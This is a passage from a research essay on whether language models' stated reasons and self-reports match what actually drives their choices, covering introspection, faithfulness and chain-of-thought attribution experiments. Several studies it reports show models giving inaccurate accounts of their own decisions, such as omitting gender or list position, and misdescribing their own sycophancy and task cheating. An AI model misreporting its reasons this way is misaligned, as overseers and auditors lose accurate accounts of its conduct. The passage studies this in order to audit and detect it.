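| Native weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the third row, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The last two rows concern 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, so the models had to decide what each would like, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. Common sense could guide both the choices and the reports, which may explain much of the 0.46 and 0.40. The improvement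 after training is more informative, because the researchers had trained the models only on reports about other characters.

### What a correlation of 0.5 does to the credit

Suppose a model picks a condo that is larger, quieter and brighter than the alternative, by the same scaled amount on each attribute. Its actual weights for size, quiet and light are 60, 40 and 20, but it reports 40, 60 and 20. The correlation between the two sets of weights is 0.5.

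| Attribute | Actual weight | Correct share | Reported weight | Share by report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 60 | 50% | 40 | 33% |
| Quiet | 40 | 33% | 60 | 50% |
| Light | 20 | 17% | 20 | 17% |

The report moves a sixth of the credit from floor area to quiet and puts the wrong attribute first. A report of 60, 20 and 40 would also have a correlation of 0.5, but would put the right attribute first. A report of 90, 80 and 70 would correlate perfectly with the actual weights but give shares of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The shares depend on the overall level and spread of the numbers, which don't affect the correlation.

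The mistaken report can even imply that the other option scores higher. If condo X is larger than condo Y by half the size range, noisier by half the noise range and equally light, X's score minus Y's is 30 − 20 = 10 under the actual weights but 20 − 30 = −10 under the reported ones. Anyone who used the reported weights to divide the credit for choosing X would be using weights under which Y scores higher.

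Assigning credit for a single decision would take more than exact weights, because an attribute contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. Quietness contributes nothing to a choice between two equally quiet condos, however heavily the model weights it.

The experiment's correlations also overstate how useful the reports are for crediting outcomes to reasons, because the weights could be negative. A model that reported every weight as either +100 or −100, always with the right sign, would reach a correlation of 0.87 with weights spread evenly over that range. If it got the sign right 81 per cent of the time, it would reach 0.54. So the correlations alone don't establish that the models could report how large their weights were. When the server agent cites three reasons for a rollback, their direction is already clear, so only the size of each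 remains to be reported.

### Recalling a preference or observing a decision

Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices without introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) develop this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, although they consider the experiment the best-controlled positive result of its kind. One of their two conditions for introspection in a strong sense is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on something inside the model that its input doesn't reveal. The experiment's random weights and separate contexts satisfy this condition, at least against an observer who can't collect the model's choices and fit weights to them.

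Their second condition is that the report must come from a representation of the model's own processing. The experiment doesn't show whether the reports meet this condition. A model that has learned "Macbeth likes low ceilings" can retrieve that fact the way it retrieves the capital of France, without observing any decision. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar distinction, using "introspection" only for access to internal states and "self-modeling" for knowledge of how one would respond.

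The difference matters for assigning credit when a decision is unusual. Suppose the server agent usually gives most weight to the timing of errors, but one night the stored note about highly rated rollbacks determines its decision. A retrieved self-description would still put timing first. That would mislead an auditor investigating that night's rollback, though it would help a team that wants to know the agent's habits.

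In an October 2026 follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for evidence inside the model. They distinguish a report's accuracy from its *grounding*, which is whether the report arises from the process it describes. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download and inspect. They left the original network unchanged and trained an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights.

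The largest model learned to choose by the intended preferences long before it could report how it was choosing. At an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model on reports. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report how they chose, and at two model sizes the reports correlated negatively with the choices.

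Atkinson and colleagues then switched off parts of the adapter, layer by layer. The results suggested that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint. They hypothesize that a preference has to be stored early enough in the network that the existing machinery for putting things into words can use it. A second experiment supports this. A mid-sized model that had failed to report its weights reported them much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

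The researchers tested grounding with 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character, one on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the later one. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the adapter on the other task. The accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same fraction of the adapter's effect.

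This overlap counts against the possibility that the model stores a description of its preferences entirely separately from the preferences it acts on. It doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, because a model that looked up one stored preference for both tasks would show the same overlap without observing a decision. The similarity measure is also too noisy to certify an individual model. Some accurate reporters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest they might be correct confabulators, which reach the right answer by an unrelated process. Across 100 characters within the early checkpoint, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20.

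Training on reports could make such disconnected answers more common. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that simple fine-tuning on self-reports can lead to "causal bypass", where the report isn't caused by the internal state it is supposed to describe. Plunkett and colleagues' models could not have memorised the answers, because the tests used characters whose weights were not included in the training on reports, but this doesn't show how the models arrived at their answers.

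The evidence is weaker for reports about a single event in the network than for reports about lasting preferences. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight downloadable models and asked each whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. In the two models he examined most closely, a simple classifier detected the alteration from the same internal activity with 75 and 96 per cent accuracy, so the activity contained the information. A model fine-tuned on this task detected every alteration in its test. The eight models had at most 15 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

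### People asked the same question

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had played a part when the interviewers suggested it.

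Another study they describe is closer to the experiment with weights. Participants read the file of a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her on four qualities, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects for intelligence, but only −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility.

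People who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate on every quality, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent or likeable. Each correlation is based on only five details, so the low ones are imprecise. Critics also objected to some of the statistics, and a reanalysis of this study found that participants did have access to their mental processes.

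Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which has outlasted the dispute, is that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Plunkett and colleagues applied it when they questioned the original models, and guessing was useless because the weights were random.

Studies of professional judgement, mostly of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, compared the weights people said they gave to each factor with weights inferred by regression from their decisions. A 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies in all the studies that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all of these studies found some agreement. They attributed the agreement to training, since a broker who has learned how much growth and earnings should count can state those weights before seeing any stocks. Singh and colleagues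 raise much the same objection about models.

Recent results for people are better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes. The average correlation between the weights a participant stated and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy estimated the weights less well, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is fairly strong evidence that participants knew something about how they chose that observers couldn't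 infer from the choices.

The accuracy of reported weights varies with the kind of choice. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found an average correlation of only 0.39 between the weights inferred from parents' choices and the importance they said each attribute had. Using the stated weights instead of the inferred ones would have changed 16 per cent of their choices.

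### The fitted weights are also a model

All these comparisons treat fitted weights as the true ones, but fitting weights requires an assumption about how the decision was made. Morris and colleagues tested that assumption and found that adding up weighted attributes best described only 40 per cent of their participants. The others used short cuts, such as considering just one attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone added up weighted attributes, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) note that regression models of judgement have been useful in hundreds of studies even when they don't match the mental operations involved. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the related point that a language model's success in predicting human decisions doesn't reveal what produced them.

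Plunkett and colleagues avoided the problem for the trained preferences by generating the choices from a weighted sum. They couldn't do this for the native preferences, and nobody does it for a working agent. In the server example, C helps only in combination with A. The agent couldn't report this on a form with one number per reason, even if it had the information.

Fitted weights can also be unstable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, found that weights fitted for one person reproduced poorly from one set of conversations to another. The reasons people reported were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves of the data. Errors in the fitted weights may therefore partly explain a low correlation between stated and fitted weights. But consistent reports can still be wrong, since someone can give the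 same inaccurate reason every time.

Reasons in a trace differ from these reports in more basic ways. The researchers listed the five attributes and required a number for each, so a model couldn't leave out an important cause or add an irrelevant one. An agent that explains a rollback decides what to mention, and it can omit the note about ratings. The models in the experiment also answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning first, so we can't tell from the results whether writing a reason down affects the choice. The choices were hypothetical, including Macbeth's choice of condo, so they had no outcomes to divide among the reasons.

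Models that choose which factors to cite are only moderately accurate. Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models to name the three factors that most influenced each output, then measured the factors' influence by editing the input. The correlation between the models' rankings and the measured influence averaged 0.35 to 0.58, depending on task and measure. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute that a model named matched the main driver inferred from its choices 61 per cent of the time.

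Models are less accurate when they answer broader questions about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' general descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour, including sycophancy and cheating on tasks, and found an average correlation of 0.04. The correlation was 0.19 when the model was given a history of its past behaviour, and 0.28 when an analyst worked from the same history.

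## A rejected candidate and the fact it was said to lack

When a model explains why it rejected an option, it often names something the option lacks. Suppose the server agent considered restarting the database but wrote that it ruled this out because the logs showed no database errors. An engineer could test that reason by adding a database error to the logs and running the agent again, without asking the agent for any weights.

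Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on questions about films and people. Each question came with four or six candidates, each with a short profile, and the model chose one. Rastogi then asked which other candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile. In a pilot, models mentioned missing information without being asked on only 21 per cent of questions, but did so on 72.5 per cent when asked. Because the model gave its reason after choosing, stating the reason can't have caused the choice, though the gap in the profile might have.

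### One question in five versions

One question was whether the director of *The Hole* (1960) or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six films. Its explanation was that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film that isn't in the question, because the profile had no information about the director's death.

Rastogi copied a sentence about a director's death from another film's profile into the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*, changing the title to match. The new sentence, which gives 2010 as the year the director died, is false. The test is still valid because the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. For comparison, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length that described the film as a season of Chilean football. Rastogi also added each sentence separately to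 the profile of *The Subterraneans*, which lacked the same fact but which the model had not mentioned.

| Added sentence | Edited profile | Model's new choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Chilean football | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
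| Chilean football | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Here the model changed its choice only when the missing fact appeared in the rejected candidate's profile, and it cited the new sentence as its reason. After the irrelevant sentence was added, it gave the same reason for the rejection as before.

The unedited version checks that the model repeats its choice when nothing has changed. Rastogi had the models always pick the most probable next token, and they repeated their choices on all 1,264 questions, so any later switch came from an edit. Adding the irrelevant sentence shows how often an edit changes the choice regardless of the edit's content. Editing the unmentioned film's profile shows whether the effect depends on which profile receives the sentence.

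### Small effects, and one that has nothing to do with reasons

Rastogi ran the test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral), first with four candidates and then with six, and on three other models with four candidates. In the table, "25 v 7" means that the model chose the edited candidate only under the first condition on 25 questions, and only under the second on 7. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, here 3.57. The p-values are corrected for twelve comparisons.

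| Comparison | First three models, four candidates | Other three models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact v irrelevant sentence, at the named rival | 25 v 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 v 6 (p = 1.0) | 32 v 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact v irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 17 v 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 v 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 v 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Named rival v unmentioned option, missing fact | 34 v 18 (p = 0.243) | 15 v 18 (p = 1.0) | 51 v 25 (p = 0.035) |
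| Named rival v unmentioned option, irrelevant sentence | 19 v 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 v 9 (p = 1.0) | 36 v 9 (p = 0.0008) |

When the first three models chose among four candidates, the missing fact moved the choice to the named rival more often than the irrelevant sentence did. The result holds if any one of the three models is left out, but the effect is small, at a net 18 questions out of about 380, or 5 per cent. It did not replicate on the other three models, which are all from the Qwen family or built on it. Those models switched so rarely that their results are compatible both with no effect and with one as large as in the first three.

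The irrelevant sentence had the strongest effect in the table, changing the choice far more often when added to the named rival than when added to the unmentioned option. The models didn't see their earlier complaints when they chose again, so they can't have been responding to them. A likely explanation is that the rival a model names is its second choice. With six candidates, the models gave the rival an average probability of 0.14 before any edit, compared with 0.06 for the unmentioned option. Almost any change might move a second choice into first place. Rastogi could check this explanation in only one model, and the result was inconclusive. Without the irrelevant sentence as a comparison, an experimenter would have counted such switches as evidence for the stated reason.

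With six candidates, the missing fact had a net advantage of 17 questions over the irrelevant sentence for the named rival (32 − 15), and the same advantage for the unmentioned option (22 − 5), which the model had never complained about. This would make sense if the models preferred candidates whose profiles contained the fact, since both options lacked it. The complaint would then describe a real preference, but it wouldn't explain why the model rejected this rival in particular. The result for the unmentioned option depends heavily on Mistral, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact match.

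The irrelevant sentences also differed from the relevant ones in other ways. They nearly always came from outside the question and read less naturally in their new setting. In the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant. Inserted dates could also change which answer the question favoured, which would make switching a sensible use of new evidence. But in the first run, the effect was larger on the questions where this could not happen.

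A programming error nearly changed the findings. Rastogi used a program to record the model's choice from each answer. An early version recorded a rejected candidate as the choice in 17.1 per cent of the answers that could be checked. In the film example, the answer after the irrelevant football sentence begins with *Nootrukku Nooru* and then rules out *The Hole in the Wall*. The program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice, which made the football sentence look as effective as the missing fact. With this error, six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

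About 32 per cent of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Readers can refute such a complaint by checking the profile, though they can't test it by adding a fact that is already there. The complaint may still describe the reason for the model's decision, if the model overlooked the fact.

A model that doesn't switch may also have given a genuine reason. If a profile lacks both the director's name and the date of death, and either gap is enough to rule the film out, filling only one doesn't change the decision, as with the server agent's reasons A and B.

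### Comparing every factor with what the explanation mentions

Rastogi's test covers only facts that the model says are missing. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of each factor in a question, whether or not the model mentioned it. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different skills. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, in 70. Its explanations usually cited skills and age, and never mentioned gender.

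Matton and colleagues call each such factor a *concept*. They define its causal effect as the average change in the model's answers when the concept takes another value:

CE = average over c′ of D( P(answer | concept changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | original question) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. For gender in the nursing example, counting only the swap, it is

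0.70 ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The *explanation-implied effect* of a concept is the proportion of explanations that credit it, which is zero for gender. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across all its concepts.

To apply this, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions of the question that removed one concept or, in the social-bias questions, swapped it between the two people. They collected 50 answers to each version. Since 50 answers give only a rough estimate, they used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts across questions.

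| Average faithfulness score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions designed to reveal social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, and the 90 per cent interval for Claude on the medical questions runs from 0.01 to 0.59. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models, and the individual cases are more informative.

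In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and GPT-4o was asked which of them is incompetent. It nearly always answered that this could not be determined. Its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. Those references had apparently been stopping it from choosing, perhaps because of safety training, but its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. In a medical case about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept. It nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

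The score also has weaknesses. It counts how often explanations credit a concept, but not how much importance they give it. In the bake-sale question, all three of Claude's effects were 0.03, so there was almost nothing for its explanations to match, yet the score was still 0.45. The method also assumes that a concept can change while everything else stays the same, which is often false.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, distinguishes two faults. An explanation is *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that had no influence. (Barez and colleagues use "soundness" differently, for the quality of the reasoning.) On a slightly modified set of the social-bias questions, two Qwen3.5 models scored 0.78 and 0.73, and Gemma-4-12B scored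 0.62. These models are much newer, but their scores are in about the same range.

Luo and colleagues also propose a remedy for incompleteness. They delete every concept that the explanation doesn't credit and ask the model again, so that the answer changes to fit the explanation. If the server agent's trace didn't mention the note about highly rated rollbacks, this method would remove the note and have the agent decide again. For the larger Qwen model, it cut the number of influential but unmentioned concepts from 12 to 6. It doesn't address unsound reasons, which stay in the input.

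### Finding out which edit matters

An auditor often doesn't know which fact to edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, mostly using prompts from real conversations. A second model reads 30 responses to a prompt, picks out an unexpected behaviour, and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses for each edit. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

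One program contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made this mistake once.

Further edits show that the two names raised the error rate far more together than separately. The rate was 87 per cent with both original names, 7 per cent with only "max", 17 per cent with only "min", and 3 per cent with neither. The interaction is therefore 0.87 − 0.07 − 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.66, most of the total effect of 0.84. Leave-one-out assigns 0.70 to "max" and 0.80 to "min", which sum to 1.50. Shapley values divide the 0.84 into 0.37 for "max" and 0.47 for "min". Reasons A and C in the server example follow the same pattern, but the rates here were measured.

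In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Position therefore strongly affected the choice, but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. These counts don't rule out fame as a second cause. Testing that would require putting an obscure show first.

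Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a reader could predict the effect of an edit without running it. Given only the conversation and a proposed edit, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked an edit that changed Gemma's behaviour above one that did not about 81 per cent of the time. Three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity did not improve Claude's predictions. Training a model on the results of edits to its own prompts made it much better at predicting the results of new edits, but a different model trained on the same results did equally well. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of the privileged access that Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

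### Asking the model for the edit

A simpler approach is to ask the model what change to the input would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models on three tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, such as age and education, so the researchers could collect a model's answer for every possible combination of values. From these they knew exactly which edits would change an answer, and which of those edits was the smallest.

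When the researchers asked simply for an edit that would change the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46 per cent of cases. That answer is correct but explains little about the decision, because it changes every feature at once and any of them could have changed the prediction. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models made edits that were too small. On the income task, the success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest effective edit 3 per cent of the time under the first instruction and 15 per cent under the second.

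The failures don't seem to come from unstable decisions or poor arithmetic. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways, 91 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's unsuccessful edits failed under every wording, and o3 made no mistakes when comparing the sizes of edits. But in 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no attempt to predict how the model itself would answer the edited question. Telling the model to do so raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

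Larger models are better at the easier version of the task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and short descriptions so that the models would classify them differently. Success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the largest models succeeded 87 to 94 per cent of the time. The researchers measured how much of the original text the models kept, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so the harder problem Mayne and colleagues found remains open.

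They also had the models list the words behind a classification and then edit only those words. The edits more closely matched the words that human annotators considered important, but they didn't change the classification more reliably. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that changed it fell from 94 to 83 per cent. Asking for reasons first made the explanations look better without making them more accurate.

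Ordinary explanations can still contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps another model predict its answers to edited questions. Explanations helped for every model tested, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from untrained models' explanations of odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. They suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since the positive result came from classifying structured data, where there are only a few possible reasons.

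### The fact and the sentence

If editing a fact in the input changes the decision, and suitable controls don't, then the decision is sensitive to that fact in that setting. This doesn't show that the written reason affected the decision. Rastogi concludes that it is "still unknown" whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

The gap remains when an agent writes its reasons before acting. Suppose an engineer removes the rise in errors from the server logs, and the agent now rolls back in 60 per cent of runs instead of all of them. The agent also stops writing reason A, because it has no rise to report. The logs may have affected the decision through the written reason or directly, the two routes that Jia and colleagues describe. Either route could produce the same 40-point drop. To separate the two routes, the engineer has to leave the logs alone and change the trace, as researchers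 have done with mathematics problems.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that the fact affects the model's choice. An employer who learns that swapping the applicants' genders changes the choice has found a serious problem, whatever the explanations mention. But a team that plans to save reason A as a written lesson for future incidents needs to know whether the written reason itself changes what the agent does, and whether the change is for the better. None of these experiments measured the consequences of a decision.

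## Reasoning steps in mathematics problems: deletion against resampling

Researchers who test written reasons by changing the trace usually work with mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. These problems also make the link from decision to outcome trivial, because an answer is right or wrong as soon as the model gives it, whereas the server agent could choose well and still be unlucky.

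Suppose pens cost £4 each or £10 for a pack of five, and a model has to work out the least that someone who needs 13 pens can pay. It writes:

1. Two packs and three single pens make 13.
2. They cost 2 × 10 + 3 × 4 = £32.
3. But buying more pens than necessary might be cheaper.
4. Three packs cost 3 × 10 = £30.
5. So the least one can pay is £30.

The model reached the right answer using an idea introduced in sentence 3 of its reasoning trace and a calculation done in sentence 4. How much credit each sentence gets depends on what the experimenter does with the rest of the trace. *Deletion* removes one sentence and keeps everything after it. *Resampling* removes the sentence and everything after it, then has the model write the rest again.

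### Writing the rest again

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Anchors*. For each sentence in a trace, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence kept and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They then compared the two sets of final answers.

Many replacements repeat the original sentence in other words, and such runs reveal little about how the model would have done without it. The researchers therefore used a small language model to score how similar each replacement was in meaning to the original. They kept only the runs in which the similarity was below 0.8, the median in their data. The *counterfactual importance* of a sentence is then

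D( P(answer | replacement differs in meaning) ‖ P(answer | original sentence kept) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Matton and colleagues also used. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers *a*, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*a*) ln[ P(*a*) / Q(*a*) ].

Suppose the model answers £30 in 95 per cent of the runs that keep sentence 3, and in 25 per cent of those with a different sentence in its place. In all other runs it answers £32. The importance of sentence 3 is

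0.25 ln(0.25 / 0.95) + 0.75 ln(0.75 / 0.05) ≈ 1.70.

For sentence 4, the figures might be 96 and 90 per cent, which gives only 0.03. Once the option of buying extra pens appears in the reasoning, the model will nearly always calculate the price of three packs in some way.

The divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. A sentence that cut the share of correct answers from 75 per cent to 5 would also score 1.70. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* makes this objection and adds that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. If the right answer stays at 50 per cent while two wrong ones go from 40 and 10 per cent to 10 and 40, the divergence is 0.42, although the model's chance of success hasn't changed. The difference in the probability of a correct answer is more useful for assigning credit. For sentence 3 it is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which corresponds to *p*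 − *p′* in the server example.

Discarding replacements that are similar to the original step can leave too few runs for a reliable score. If 95 of 100 replacements repeat the original, the score depends on the other five runs, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than about ten are unreliable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* avoids this problem by keeping all the replacements. Its measure, *advantage*, is the chance of reaching the trace's final answer after a step minus the chance just before it. But a step that the model would always have written scores zero, even if the answer logically requires it.

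A third option is to write the replacement step rather than have the model generate it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes replacing a step with a corrupted or incompatible one and then having the model continue. This guarantees a difference in meaning, but it measures the harm done by a bad step, which may be greater than the harm of having no step.

### Planning, backtracking and computation

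Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten competition problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences containing plans, or doubts that often came with backtracking, affected the answer more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. The ranking was the same in a smaller model based on Llama.

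One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily over several sentences. Then, in sentence 13, the model suggested converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. No other sentence in the trace had higher counterfactual importance.

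The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. One began "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", and that run reached the right answer. The similarity filter is necessary because a replacement that makes the same suggestion as sentence 13 can't show what happens without that suggestion. Three of the other four replacements led to wrong answers.

An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model just before and just after the sentence and make it answer each time. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations appeared to matter most. The pens problem shows how this method can mislead. Interrupted after sentence 3, the model might still answer £32, because it hasn't yet worked out the price of three packs. Interrupted after sentence 4, it answers £30. The method therefore credits sentence 4, although the model would almost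 certainly have done that calculation once it had written sentence 3. In the binary problem, the method entirely missed the importance of sentence 13.

The finding about planning comes from only 20 traces per model, and it doesn't hold everywhere. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* resampled the traces of a small Qwen model and counted the steps that changed the chance of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the model used its long "thinking" mode and answered correctly, calculations and expressions of doubt were among the kinds of step most likely to cause such a change. Some of the disagreement may arise because problems differ in how much of their difficulty lies in finding an approach rather than carrying it out.

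Such steps were also rare, at about 2 per cent of all steps without thinking mode and a smaller share with it. Reading the trace was a poor way to find them. In one trace, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second time, it wrote that the coordinates of a particular point might be wrong, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

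### Deleting a sentence and keeping the rest

Resampling is expensive. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences requires 14,400 of them, each of which may run to thousands of tokens. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT, which never asks the model to write anything new. It has three steps:

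1. Divide the question and the model's response into units, such as sentences or paragraphs, and delete one unit at a time.
2. Run each shortened text through the model, and record the log-probability it gives to every remaining unit of the response, averaged over the unit's tokens.
3. For each unit *t* of the response, fit a linear model that predicts its log-probability from which earlier units are present.

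In simplified notation, the linear model is

log P(unit *t*) ≈ γₜ + Σ βⱼₜ × (1 if unit *j* is present, 0 if it is not),

where the sum runs over all the units before *t*. The coefficient βⱼₜ is the importance of unit *j* for unit *t*, and γₜ is the predicted log-probability with no earlier units at all. The method therefore produces a whole table of scores, one for each pair of units, where counterfactual importance gives each sentence a single score for its effect on the answer.

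With S units in the question and T in the response, the method needs S + T passes through the model. Each pass takes much less compute than generating a continuation, because the model only processes existing text. A single pass also measures how deleting one unit affects every later unit.

### What single deletions can't detect

With single deletions, the linear model adds nothing to leave-one-out. Write L for the log-probability of unit *t* in the full text, and L₋ⱼ for its log-probability with unit *j* deleted. The model has to match

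L = γ + (sum of all the β)

L₋ⱼ = γ + (sum of all the β) − βⱼ.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives βⱼ = L − L₋ⱼ, the leave-one-out difference. If *t* has 50 earlier units, there are 51 coefficients and 51 different measurements, so the fit is always perfect. Deleting a unit after *t* has no effect, because the model reads from left to right. The regression could give a different result only if it penalized large coefficients, and Wei and colleagues used no such penalty in their experiments.

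A perfect fit may look like evidence that the effects really are additive, but single deletions can't test that. Suppose the pen trace had an extra sentence, 4b, reading "That is £30 instead of £32." Sentence 5 could then take its figure from either sentence 4 or sentence 4b:

| Sentences deleted | Log-probability of sentence 5 |
|---|---|
| none | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.15 |
| 4b | −0.15 |
| 4 and 4b | −0.90 |

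The first three rows give each sentence a score of 0.05, so the linear model predicts that deleting both would lower the log-probability by 0.10, but it falls by 0.80. This is the same problem as with Newton and Leibniz, and it is probably common in traces because models often restate their results.

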